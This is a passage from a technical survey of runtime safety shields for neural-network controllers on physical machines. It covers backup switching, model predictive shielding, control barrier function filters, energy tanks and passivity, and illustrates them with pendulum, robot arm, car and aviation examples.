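A shield may need to take over because damage has changed the machine. *RSimplex* considers an inverted pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheels add friction, so an ellipsoid computed for the undamaged cart may no longer be invariant. It adds a monitor that estimates how much the measured motion differs from the model. The shield takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the state is still well inside the safe set. The backup controller is designed to tolerate such differences up to a known size. The monitor works whether or not the network's commands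 are sensible, because it uses the commands that the motor actually receives. Its guarantee assumes that the sensors and motors still function.

### Predicting one period ahead

Some backups never bring the machine to rest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose backup alternately fills and drains it, so the level never settles and there is no equilibrium for an ellipsoid to surround. They instead use a barrier certificate for the machine under its backup, and treat the states on the certificate's safe side as recoverable. The shield then only has to compute reachable states for one short period ahead. If even this takes too long, it can look the answers up in a table computed in advance, but it will then make more unnecessary interventions.

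Damare and colleagues replace the computation of reachable states with a formula. They predict the barrier function at the next check from its value and its first few time derivatives under the network's command:

h(next) ≈ h + ηh' + η²h''/2 + …,

where η is the length of a period. They subtract the largest error that the missing terms could cause, and the shield takes over if the result is zero or less. It also takes over near the edge of the range of states for which the error bound holds. The prediction applies to the end of the period, so it could miss a brief dip in h before then, though a short period makes this unlikely.

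One test of the shield used a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the shield made one decision in each 3.2-millisecond period. To check whether the shield intervened too early, the test used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the shield took over after 127.4 periods on average, at 492.1 volts. Without it, the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit after 130.2 periods, about three periods (nine milliseconds) later.

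In the simplest configuration, the shielded neural controller brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup. The shield never intervened in those runs, so it did not reduce the neural controller's performance. The dummy controller was the harder test of the takeover rule.

### How far ahead must the shield look?

If the model is exact, the shield only needs to predict one period ahead. Jäger and colleagues showed how much this can change on a real robot, which had to stay within one metre of the path it was following. They introduced a fault by reversing the main controller's steering commands, and varied how far ahead the shield predicted the effect.

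In simulations with the same equations that they had used to design the shield, looking one period ahead (0.05 seconds) kept the robot within one metre in all 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres. On the real robot, the largest deviations were as follows:

| Prediction horizon | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
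| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

Only the longest horizon kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. It made up for effects missing from the model, such as slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found this horizon by trial, so it is an empirical safety margin and not part of the proof. They suggest adding those effects to the model in future work.

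Their shield also has two backups. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers faster. The shield accepts a command if either backup could recover from the predicted state. After a takeover, it can begin with the slower backup and switch to the faster one once that is safe. Having both backups let the robot go slightly further off the path before the shield took over. In the simulations with matching equations, the average distance at takeover was 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one backup was available.

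The recoverable region depends on how sharply the path bends. At design time, a program computes a separate region for each range of curvature. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup. At runtime, the shield accepts states that belong to all the regions for the curvatures ahead. The method combines both approaches to recovery by surrounding the path with an ellipsoid from a Lyapunov function and using predicted motions to find which states outside the ellipsoid lead into it.

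In a final test, the main controller was a network trained to imitate a human driver. With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The shield intervened about once per run, for at most about a second.

### Simulating the escape

A shield does not need to know the whole recoverable region if it can test single states quickly enough. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposes the following check in each period:

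1. Predict the state after one period of the network's command.
2. From that state, simulate the backup for up to N periods.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, apply the network's command. Otherwise, apply the backup's.

If the third step rejects a command, the machine is still in a state that passed the previous check, so the backup can recover from it. The check takes time proportional to N, and if it takes too long, the shield can safely treat it as failed.

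For the pendulum at 50 degrees, moving inwards with E = 0.55, the simulated energy would fall below 0.5 after about 15 periods of 0.05 units. If N is large enough, the shield classifies this state as recoverable, which a fixed energy limit would not do. The simulation still has to reach the invariant set E ≤ 0.5.

Bastani divides the backup into two stages. For a walking robot, a recovery policy first brings it to a stop, and a simple feedback controller then keeps it standing. The recovery policy can itself be a neural network, because the shield relies on it only after a simulation has shown that it works from the state in question. A poor policy makes the shield intervene more often but does not make the robot unsafe. The proof assumes exactly known dynamics with no randomness, and known obstacle positions.

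Simulations can also enlarge a recoverable region over time. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), the shield starts with a region verified at design time. When the advanced controller tries to leave it, the backup takes over, and a program tries to prove that the backup could also have recovered from the state outside. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state to the region, along with every state the backup would pass through while recovering. If the proof fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the region. The shield therefore intervenes less often as the region grows to include states the advanced controller tends to visit. This design uses no Lyapunov function. Maderbacher and colleagues tested it on a simulated race track.

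### Aviation

Aviation has the most operational experience with this kind of shield. Its best-known example is the F-16's ground-collision system, which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016. The system continually predicts the escape path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, compares this path with a stored terrain map, and takes over when the path would come too close to the ground. The US Air Force has had the system in service since 2014.

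A Lyapunov function would be of little use for this task. The terrain is different at every moment, so an invariant set computed in advance would not fit it. The aircraft also needs only one manoeuvre that clears the ground, after which the pilot can resume control, so it does not have to return to an equilibrium. That manoeuvre is short and always the same, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting a manoeuvre therefore suits a machine that moves through changing surroundings, while a fixed set works well for one that stays near a single operating point.

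Aviation standards also use Hobbs and colleagues' term for such shields, run time assurance. ASTM International published the first version of its standard F3269 in 2017. The standard describes how a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep an unmanned aircraft safe when its main software is too complex to certify by conventional methods. The handbook MIL-HDBK-516C sets out the general airworthiness criteria for US military aircraft. A shield can help an aircraft with a learned controller meet such criteria, but engineers then have to certify the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions.

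## How can a shield correct an action without replacing the controller?

A shield can correct an action by computing which inputs are safe in the current state and applying the one closest to the network's command. If the machine has a single limit and its dynamics are linear in the input, one short formula gives that input. The formula fails in states where the motor has no effect on the energy, and it can produce enormous inputs near those states.

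### Control Lyapunov functions

A control Lyapunov function extends the ordinary Lyapunov function, which assumes a fixed controller, to machines whose input can still be chosen. It is a smooth, positive definite and radially unbounded function V for which, at every state except the equilibrium, some input makes V decrease.

Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, showed that continuous feedback can stabilise a system exactly when the system has a smooth function of this kind. For some systems this is true only with relaxed controls, which in practice means switching very rapidly between inputs. Systems that are linear in the input do not need relaxed controls.

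Artstein's proof did not lead to a practical formula for the controller. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one for systems of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u. With one input, the chain rule gives

dV/dt = a + su, where a = ∇V·f(x) and s = ∇V·g(x).

Here a is the rate at which V would change without any input, and s is the input's leverage on V. If s is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign always makes V fall. So V is a control Lyapunov function exactly when a is negative at every state, other than the equilibrium, where s = 0. Sontag's controller is

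u = −(a + √(a² + s⁴))/s if s ≠ 0, and u = 0 if s = 0.

Substituting the formula for u into dV/dt = a + su gives dV/dt = −√(a² + s⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. For example, the nonzero solutions of x' = x³ become infinite in finite time, but an input can stabilize the system. For x' = x³ + u and V = ½x², we have a = x⁴ and s = x. The formula then gives x' = −x√(x⁴ + 1), whose solutions converge to zero from every starting point.

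Dividing by s doesn't make u blow up when s is small and a is negative, because the numerator is then far smaller than s, so u tends to zero. The controller is continuous at the equilibrium if smaller and smaller inputs are enough to make V fall as the state approaches it.

Many inputs usually make V decrease, and a correcting shield can pick the one nearest to the network's output. A shield that always applied Sontag's formula would ignore that output, because the formula is a complete controller.

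### The allowed inputs form a half-space

A shield can ask V to shrink at a given rate, dV/dt ≤ −αV, or only to stay below a level c, which is the barrier condition dV/dt ≤ α(c − V). In either case, replacing dV/dt with a + s·u turns the condition into

s·u ≤ r.

The decay condition has r = −a − αV, and the barrier condition has r = −a + α(c − V), so the barrier condition is looser by αc.

With several motors, s and u are lists of numbers, and s·u is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Since s and r depend only on the state, the shield can compute them before it sets u. For one motor, the allowed torques lie on one side of a fixed number. For two motors they fill a half-plane, and for more motors a half-space. A barrier function that does not come from a Lyapunov function also gives a half-space, because dh/dt is still linear in u.

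### The closest allowed input

Write u_net for the network's command. The correcting shield solves the following problem at each step:

minimise ½|u − u_net|² subject to s·u ≤ r.

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic quantity under a linear constraint. If at least one input is allowed, exactly one allowed input is closest to the controller's. Ames and colleagues also use such programs to pursue a goal, given by a control Lyapunov function, subject to a barrier condition.

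With a single constraint, the shield does not need an optimisation program. If u_net satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise the closest allowed input is on the boundary, where s·u = r, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction of −s. Setting u = u_net − λs and solving for λ gives λ = (s·u_net − r)/|s|². One formula covers both cases:

u = u_net − max(0, s·u_net − r)/|s|² × s.

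Suppose an arm has two joints moving at speeds 0.6 and 0.8, and its motors may supply a total power of at most 0.5. Then s = (0.6, 0.8) and r = 0.5. The network outputs torques of 1 and 0.5, which would supply a power of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The excess is 0.5 and |s|² is 1, so the shield subtracts 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and applies torques of 0.7 and 0.1. The faster joint gets the larger correction because each unit of torque there changes the power more.

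### Correcting the pendulum

For the pendulum with V = E, a is −0.1ω² and s is ω. Suppose it passes through the bottom at speed 0.9 and the network proposes a torque of 0.5. The energy is 0.405, which leaves a margin of 0.095 below the limit of 0.5. With α = 1, the barrier condition is

0.9u − 0.081 ≤ 0.095,

so u can be at most 0.196. The shield applies 0.196. The pendulum still gains energy, but at a rate of 0.095 instead of 0.369.

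The decay condition dE/dt ≤ −E is much stricter:

0.9u − 0.081 ≤ −0.405,

which gives u ≤ −0.36. The shield would now reverse the network's command and brake, so a shield that only has to enforce the energy limit should use the barrier condition.

### Where the input has no leverage

At the top of each swing ω is zero, so no torque can change the energy at that instant. The decay condition then becomes 0 ≤ −αE, which is false everywhere except at the bottom. The quadratic program is therefore infeasible, meaning it has no solution, and lowering α does not help because the condition fails for every positive α. E fails Sontag's test for the same reason, since a is zero instead of negative where s = 0.

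The decay condition requires large torques even before the pendulum stops. At 30 degrees and an outward speed of 0.01, it requires a torque of −13.4, over 13 times the torque that holds the rod horizontal. At the same speed inwards, it requires +13.4. The torque from Sontag's formula does not grow in this way, because the decrease the formula requires approaches the decrease that occurs without any input.

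The barrier condition avoids this problem. At ω = 0 it becomes 0 ≤ 0.5 − E, which is true throughout the safe set.

To enforce decay as well, the designer needs a V that decreases on its own wherever the motor cannot affect V's rate of change. The earlier function V = E + 0.05ω sin θ does this. Its s is ω + 0.05 sin θ, and wherever s = 0 and the angle is at most 60 degrees, V falls at a rate of at least 0.075V. If the motor is strong enough, a filter with α = 0.075 is therefore always feasible in this range, but one with α = 1 is not always feasible.

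A shield cannot directly change dh/dt if the input does not appear in it. For example, if the designer limits only the angle, with h = π/3 − θ, then dh/dt = −ω, which does not contain the torque. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) excludes such cases by assuming that the input appears in the barrier function's derivative. High-order barrier functions handle them by differentiating again until the input appears. An energy limit does not need this because E depends on both angle and speed.

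### Several limits at once

Each additional limit adds another half-space, and the input has to be in all of them. Moving the command to one boundary may push it across another. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) handles two limits case by case. If the command violates neither, the filter leaves it unchanged. If it violates one, the filter projects it onto that boundary and checks the other limit. If the projected command violates that limit, the filter solves two linear equations for the corner where the boundaries meet.

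The number of cases grows quickly as limits are added. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) gives closed-form solutions for any number of limits and uses them to decide when the machine can skip the optimisation program. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) starts from a simpler correction that uses only the violated limits. This correction does not always give the closest allowed input, so the method tests whether it does and runs a short search if not.

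### A learned Lyapunov function for a robot arm

The formula works with any differentiable V, including one that a neural network has learned. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They began with a classical controller by Slotine and Li, which estimates the arm's physical parameters as it moves. A network trained by reinforcement learning adds a limited torque to that controller's output, and another network estimates forces missing from the model. The Lyapunov function is

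V = xᵀP(x)x, with P(x) = L(x)L(x)ᵀ + εI.

A third network outputs the triangular matrix L(x). For any L, LLᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so V is at least ε|x|² and is therefore positive definite without any check. Torques enter a robot arm's equations linearly, so the closed-form filter can be used to enforce dV/dt ≤ −αV.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that this filter is feasible at every state exactly when a + αV ≤ 0 wherever s = 0. They call this the drift-decay condition. It is restrictive because, for an arm with n motors, s = 0 imposes only n equations on the state. Their two-joint arm has ten state variables, so the states where s = 0 typically form an eight-dimensional surface.

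If the condition holds and the model is exact, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) while the arm stays in the region considered. If the model's error is at most δ, the filter can subtract from r a margin of δ times the largest gradient of V, and the same bound holds.

Under this guarantee, |x| can still grow to as much as 316 times its starting value while V shrinks, because V can be as small as 0.001|x|² and, with the paper's typical constants, as large as about 100|x|². The guarantee also conflicts with the arm's task of following a moving target. Since x contains the joint angles as well as the tracking errors, both would have to reach zero for V to shrink to zero, which is impossible while the target keeps moving. The assumptions of the proof therefore cannot all hold throughout a long tracking run.

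The measured results come from a different setting of the filter. In the main test, the two-joint arm carried a payload of 0.4 kilograms, the middle of the range where the network performed best. Cirrincione and Fagiolini switched components of one trained system on and off, with the following tracking errors in radians:

| What controlled the arm | Normal friction | Fivefold friction |
|---|---|---|
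| Slotine and Li's controller alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| Learned torque added, no filter | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Filter with a hand-derived V | 0.397 | 0.374 |
| The same, with the learned force estimate | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Filter with the learned V and force estimate | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.452 |

The learned V reduced the error by 41% with normal friction and 24% with fivefold friction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini credit it with most of the gain, which fits the figures for normal friction, but with fivefold friction the learned torque alone reduced the error by 18%. The learned force estimate lowered the error from 0.374 to 0.327 with the hand-derived V and fivefold friction, although they conclude that it had no effect. The comparison may favour the learned V, because they trained the torque network alongside it and did not retrain the network for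 the other versions.

The best version had no margin for model error, so the robust proof does not cover it. Adding the margin made the arm track its target less accurately than it did under the original controller. The original controller was itself a weak baseline, because the target moved the joints by only 0.5 and 0.4 radians to each side and the controller's error was almost as large as that motion. The best version also used α = 1, whereas Cirrincione and Fagiolini report that values between 0.1 and 0.3 were sufficient during training.

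Other payloads gave much worse results. In a separate evaluation with eight payloads and two friction levels, the learned system beat the original controller in only three of the 16 combinations. With no payload and normal friction, the average error was 22 radians, or three and a half turns, compared with 0.5 for the original controller. At 0.2 kilograms it was 3.6 radians. (For 0.2 kilograms and fivefold friction, the text reports a 32% improvement, but the results table shows an error more than twice the original controller's.)

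Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the failure without a payload partly to the division by |s|², which turns small numerical errors into large torques near the states without leverage. Turning the filter off when |s|² was below about 0.001 reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the learned torque probably contributed too.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini also simulated a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm, whose state has 35 numbers. They compared the learned system with a controller that used the arm's exact equations. After 40 training episodes, the learned system's error was 0.1647 radians, 1.7% above the controller's 0.162, and the filter intervened in 36% of steps. The method ran on a larger arm without becoming unstable, but it did not improve the tracking. They expected this because a network has little to correct when the model is exact. Their statistical bound for checking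 V from samples gives no useful information above ten dimensions, so it does not certify V for this arm.

Reusing a partly trained V caused another problem. Nine variants resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. Seven used different reward formulas, one used normal friction, and one gave the model masses that were wrong by a factor of 1.3. The error always ended between 0.178 and 0.186, and the filter intervened in about 70% of steps. Even the reward that had worked well from a fresh start gave an error of 0.1777 and an intervention rate of 71%. The paper attributes this to V adapting to the motions in its training data, which makes the filter resist any departure from them. It recommends training V from scratch whenever the task or reward changes.

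### A shield for a car

Steering does not enter a car's dynamics linearly, so the safe steering angles do not form a half-space. Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023), in *EnergyShield*, use a barrier-based shield for this case, which Ferlez and others had designed earlier. It models the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and keeps it outside a circle of radius R around an obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle's centre and ξ the car's heading, the barrier function is

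h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/d.

The heading is 0 degrees when the car points away from the obstacle and 180 degrees when the car points at it. The designer chooses σ, between 0 and 1, to suit the car's dimensions. With R = 4 metres and σ = 0.5, for example, a car pointing away may be as close as 4 metres to the obstacle's centre, but one driving towards it must stay at least 8 metres away. A small neural network approximates the boundary between safe and unsafe steering angles, so the shield needs very little computation.

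The "energy" in *EnergyShield* is electricity, and h is not a Lyapunov function. Large driving networks can use enough power to cut a car's range by up to 15%. The car can save some of this power by sending its sensor data wirelessly to nearby computers, but it has to keep its old command while it waits for the answer. Odema and colleagues use h to calculate how long this is safe, in effect dividing the current margin by the fastest rate at which it could shrink. If no answer arrives in that time, the car computes its next command on board.

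They tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA on a 100-metre track with four pedestrians as obstacles. Without the shield, the trained controller finished 65.7% of 35 runs without a collision, and 22.9% when the pedestrians' positions varied more. With the shield, it finished every run without a collision. It also drove further from the centre of its lane, averaging 2.9 metres away instead of 0.9.

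Sending computations off the car saved 24% of the network's electricity if the car made a new request as soon as it received an answer, and 54% if it always waited for the full safe time. Within four metres of an obstacle, sending them away saved almost nothing because the safe waiting time was too short.

The safety proof assumes one stationary obstacle, a capped speed and exact knowledge of the car's state. The simulator supplied exact positions, but there were four obstacles, and the shield responded only to the nearest. The proof therefore doesn't cover the perfect record in these tests.

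### Correction or switching?

A correcting shield can change its output gradually. The table compares it with the simple switching rule, which turns the pendulum's motor off when E exceeds 0.45. The pendulum is at the bottom, and the network always proposes a torque of 0.5.

| Speed | Torque after correction (α = 1) | Torque after switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
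| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The correcting shield intervenes earlier but leaves some of the command in place. With α = 10, it would leave the torque at 0.5 until the speed reached 0.96, then reduce it to 0.1 by the time the speed reached 1. A large α therefore leaves the network's command unchanged for longer but makes the correction more abrupt.

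*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) finds the same gradual behaviour for linear systems with two state variables and one limit. The formula for the dynamics changes when the filter becomes active, but the dynamics do not jump. Some filters can jump, including the pendulum's, which can do so at one point, the top of a swing with E exactly 0.5. Just before that point, the largest outward torque allowed is almost zero, but at the top any torque is allowed. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the corrected input cannot change arbitrarily fast with the state.

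Switching shields can require very little computation. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a quadcopter shield that computes a safe command as a linear function of the aircraft's angle and angular velocity. If the network's command differs from the safe command by more than 0.59, the shield substitutes the safe one. Across the paper's test systems, shields of this kind took 2.2 times less computing time and 3.9 times less memory than earlier ones that evaluate long polynomials, and they intervened 1.5 times less often. But every intervention on the quadcopter changes the command by more than 0.59, so this design cannot make small corrections.

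The closed-form filter also takes little computation, but it needs the model at every step to calculate a and s, whereas the quadcopter's shield uses a model only at design time. Correction is even harder when the shield has to predict the state at the next sample, because V(next) is generally not linear in u. The allowed inputs may then form an irregular set, and finding the one closest to the controller's input can take too long.

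He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, learn a function Q(x, u) that estimates how close an input u, applied in state x, would bring the machine to its limit. Positive values mean that the next state would be outside the safe set. They restrict Q to be a convex quadratic function of u, which makes it easy to find the safe input closest to the controller's choice but makes Q less accurate.

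A margin can make up for errors in the learned Q. Suppose that in every safe state some input has a true value of at most −λ, and that the learned Q is wrong by at most Δ, where Δ ≤ λ/2. The filter accepts inputs whose learned value is at most −λ + Δ. In a safe state, at least one input always passes. Any input that passes has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is not positive, so the next state is safe.

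He and colleagues tested several such filters on a simulated inverted pendulum between elastic walls. The versions with this margin kept almost all motions within the limits. Performance fell by at most about 34% in any test, and that loss came with a Q that was not restricted to a quadratic form. The learned filter does not need a model while the machine runs, but they used one to generate its training data.

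## When can the machine's physical energy serve as the certificate?

A machine's physical energy can serve as the certificate when the danger comes from the energy the machine holds or could release. For a robot arm, this means the designer doesn't have to search for a Lyapunov function, and a program can track the energy the motors supply using only torques and joint movements. But an energy limit does not control where the arm goes, or how hard it presses while standing still. Electricity grids have energy functions of a similar form, and engineers can use them to design learned controllers that are stable without a shield.

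### Passivity

A system is passive if its stored energy never grows by more than the energy it receives. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, write this as

S(x(t)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y·u ds

for every input u and every time t. The storage function S is a nonnegative function of the state, and the output y is a quantity whose product with u is power. The pendulum is passive with S = E, the torque as u and the angular speed as y, because dE/dt = ωu − 0.1ω² is at most ωu. Without input, S cannot rise, so any positive definite S is a Lyapunov function.

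The same holds for a robot arm with joint angles q and joint torques τ. Its equation of motion is

M(q)q'' + C(q, q')q' + Dq' + ∂U/∂q = τ,

where M describes the arm's inertia, C the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, D the friction and U the potential energy. The total energy is E = ½q'ᵀMq' + U. Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives

dE/dt = q'·τ − q'ᵀDq' + ½q'ᵀ(M' − 2C)q'.

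The last term is always zero, because the forces in C only move energy between the joints. Friction never adds energy, so dE/dt ≤ q'·τ.

When two passive systems touch, one receives the power that the other delivers. These two power terms cancel when the storage functions' rates of change are added, so the total stored energy cannot rise unless something else supplies energy. An arm that is passive at its point of contact therefore cannot start an ever-growing oscillation with a passive object, and proving this requires no model of the object. A person can add energy through their muscles, so this argument does not cover all contact with people.

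Conversely, for any controlled robot that is not passive, some passive object will make the combination unstable. Many roboticists therefore treat passivity as a requirement, but Califano and colleagues question whether every task needs it. Walking, for example, takes a continuous supply of energy, which a purely passive design cannot provide.

### Energy tanks

Motors draw on an outside power supply, so a controller can pump energy into an arm without limit. An energy tank is a number in the control program that prevents this by paying for the energy the motors put in. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, use the following steps in each control period k:

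1. If the tank's level eₖ is above a small reserve, apply the controller's torques wₖ. Otherwise apply zero torque.
2. At the end of the period, calculate the work that the motors did, wₖ·(qₖ₊₁ − qₖ). This is exact if the torques stayed constant during the period.
3. Update the tank: eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − max(0, wₖ·(qₖ₊₁ − qₖ)).

Suppose the pendulum's tank holds 0.20 and the network applies a torque of 0.5 while the pendulum moves 0.04 radians in the same direction. The motor does 0.02 of work, and the tank drops to 0.18. Nine more periods like this would empty the tank. If the network instead brakes with a torque of −0.5 over the next 0.04 radians, the work is negative and the tank stays at 0.18. Some other designs would add the absorbed energy back, returning the tank to 0.20.

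The arm's energy can rise by no more than the motors' work plus the energy the surroundings supply, and the program deducts all of the motors' work from the tank's level. The arm's energy plus the tank's level is therefore a storage function for the whole system, whatever the network does. The reserve has to cover the most work the motors could do in one period, because the program checks the level before that period's work is known.

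If the pendulum starts with energy E₀ and a tank of 0.5 − E₀, E can never exceed 0.5 unless something external pushes it. The barrier function h = 0.5 − E enforces the same limit, but it restricts only the energy present now, while the tank restricts the total energy ever supplied. Once friction has used up the tank's energy, the network can do nothing until a supervising program refills the tank.

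A full tank can also empty dangerously fast. In an example from Califano and colleagues, a force of 1 accelerates a mass of 1 from rest, drawing on a tank that holds 1 unit of energy. After √2 units of time, all of the tank's energy has gone into the mass. A tank holding 100 units would let the mass reach ten times the speed, and the system would still be passive. Designers therefore also limit the power drawn from the tank. If the limit is 0.2 and a torque of 0.5 at speed 0.8 would supply 0.4, the program halves the torque. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) uses such "valves" to reduce energy-injecting actions, down to zero when the tank reaches its minimum.

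### Tanks and reinforcement learning

An energy tank can be added to a network that someone else has already trained. The main difficulty is choosing the tank's size. Zanella and colleagues ran a trained network without a tank for 100 episodes and used the highest energy consumption as the tank's starting level. If the tank runs out, something unusual has happened. They tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm opening a door. When they applied an external force, the arm's energy consumption kept growing without the tank but stayed within the budget with it.

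They also trained a network to balance a pendulum upright with the tank in place, ending each episode when the tank ran out. It learned more slowly than a network without a tank, but reached the same reward and used less energy. During training, the network without a tank sometimes used almost 50 times as much. Rewards have to be nonnegative in this setup, because a network that received negative rewards could improve its score by emptying the tank to end the episode early.

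Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, compared training with energy limits, filtering the trained network's commands, and doing both. Their robot had to find its way through a maze by touch. The network chose the arm's movements and stiffness, and the tank supplied the energy for increases in stiffness. A network trained without energy limits solved the simulated maze in every test, but it consistently exceeded the 0.5-watt power limit they set. With the filter on, it stayed within the limit and still solved the maze.

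On a real Franka arm, however, that filtered network failed in one of three runs because it pressed too hard at a turn. The three networks trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine of their runs. These are only a few runs, but the failure shows that a passive robot can still apply too much force. Very tight limits also made learning unreliable. Networks trained with an 8-joule tank and a 0.7-watt power limit solved an average of 62 out of 100 simulated mazes, with a standard deviation of 40.

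Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues at the University of Verona combined an energy tank with a Lyapunov function in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems* (2026). They trained a network to swing up a pole on a moving cart. A standard linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function V takes over once V is small enough. The training penalises the network for staying outside the region where the linear controller takes over, and treats running out of energy as a constraint violation. After training, the tank can also cut off the motor.

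They compared this method with the same kind of network trained without the tank, and with a classical energy-based swing-up controller. In simulation, both networks kept the cart on its 40-centimetre track, while the classical controller would have needed almost a metre to one side. The network trained with the tank used the least energy. On the real machine, it stabilised the pole in under three seconds, while the classical controller took five, but all three methods eventually used up their energy budgets.

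Further tests on the real machine showed the limits of the guarantee. The controller recovered from several pushes, but after a large one it emptied the tank. The program cut the motor's force to zero, and the pole never returned upright. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as safe because the controller stopped adding energy. But the result contradicts their theorem that the whole system always converges. The proof assumes that the network can always bring the pole back to the linear controller's region.

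The tank also started with a very large budget, 312 joules, although raising this 80-gram pole from hanging to upright takes only about 0.17 joules. Friction accounts for some of the difference, but a budget that large does little to restrict a single dangerous movement. In a simulation of a six-joint arm, the starting level corresponds to 125,000 joules, enough to lift 100 kilograms by 127 metres.

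### Barriers that include kinetic energy

A designer who wants to keep an arm away from an obstacle usually has a function h(q) of its position. As with the pendulum's angle limit, the torque does not appear in dh/dt. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, solve this by including the kinetic energy:

h_D = αₑh(q) − ½q'ᵀM(q)q' ≥ 0,

where αₑ is a positive constant. The arm's kinetic energy may be at most αₑh, so the arm has to slow down as it approaches the obstacle. Since kinetic energy is never negative, h_D ≥ 0 also ensures h ≥ 0.

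The torque does appear in the derivative of h_D. The centrifugal and Coriolis terms cancel as they did for passivity, so the shield does not need a model of them. As with the pendulum's energy limit, the barrier condition holds even when the arm stands still. The quadratic program therefore has a solution everywhere in the safe set if every joint has a motor and the torques are unlimited.

For the pendulum with an upper angle limit of 60 degrees, the barrier with h = π/3 − θ and αₑ = 1 permits speeds up to 1.45 at the bottom and 0.42 at 55 degrees. The energy limit E ≤ 0.5 permits a speed of only 1 at the bottom, but it needs no braking. At speed 1.45, the barrier requires the motor to brake with a torque of at least 0.86, so the barrier's guarantee depends on the motor working.

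In a simulation of a six-joint arm, a barrier that ignored the dynamics kept the arm clear of an obstacle at cautious settings but not at faster ones. The barrier that included kinetic energy kept it clear at every setting tested. Larger values of αₑ let the arm move faster and closer to the obstacle.

Some shields limit only the kinetic energy, with h = K_max − K. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the correction from such a shield never adds energy, because it always acts against the joint velocities. So if the original controller is passive, the shielded controller is also passive, without an energy tank.

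In a test on a real Franka arm, the target jumped by 40 centimetres. The arm reached a kinetic energy of 2.3 joules without the shield and stayed within the 1-joule limit with it. In another test, a string under 50 newtons of tension suddenly came loose, as if the arm had slipped off a surface. The arm then briefly exceeded the limit at the least cautious setting, probably because the motors could not change their torque fast enough.

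A person's push can also break the limit, since the shield does not control the energy the push adds. If the push supplies a steady power P and the shield uses the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh, the excess energy settles at P/γ. For example, at 10 watts and γ = 50, it would be 0.2 joules. A smaller γ makes the shield more cautious about the controller's commands but less effective against pushes. Estimating the push from the arm's sensors reduced the excess but did not remove it.

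### How much energy may a robot carry into a person?

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on contact between people and industrial robots. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain how to turn the specification's force limits into limits on speed and energy. They model a collision as a robot of mass m_R hitting a body part of mass m_H through a spring of stiffness k, which represents the soft tissue.

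At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed, and the kinetic energy lost by then is in the spring. If the tissue can tolerate a force F, it can store at most F²/2k, so the impact speed v must satisfy

½ · m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v² ≤ F²/2k.

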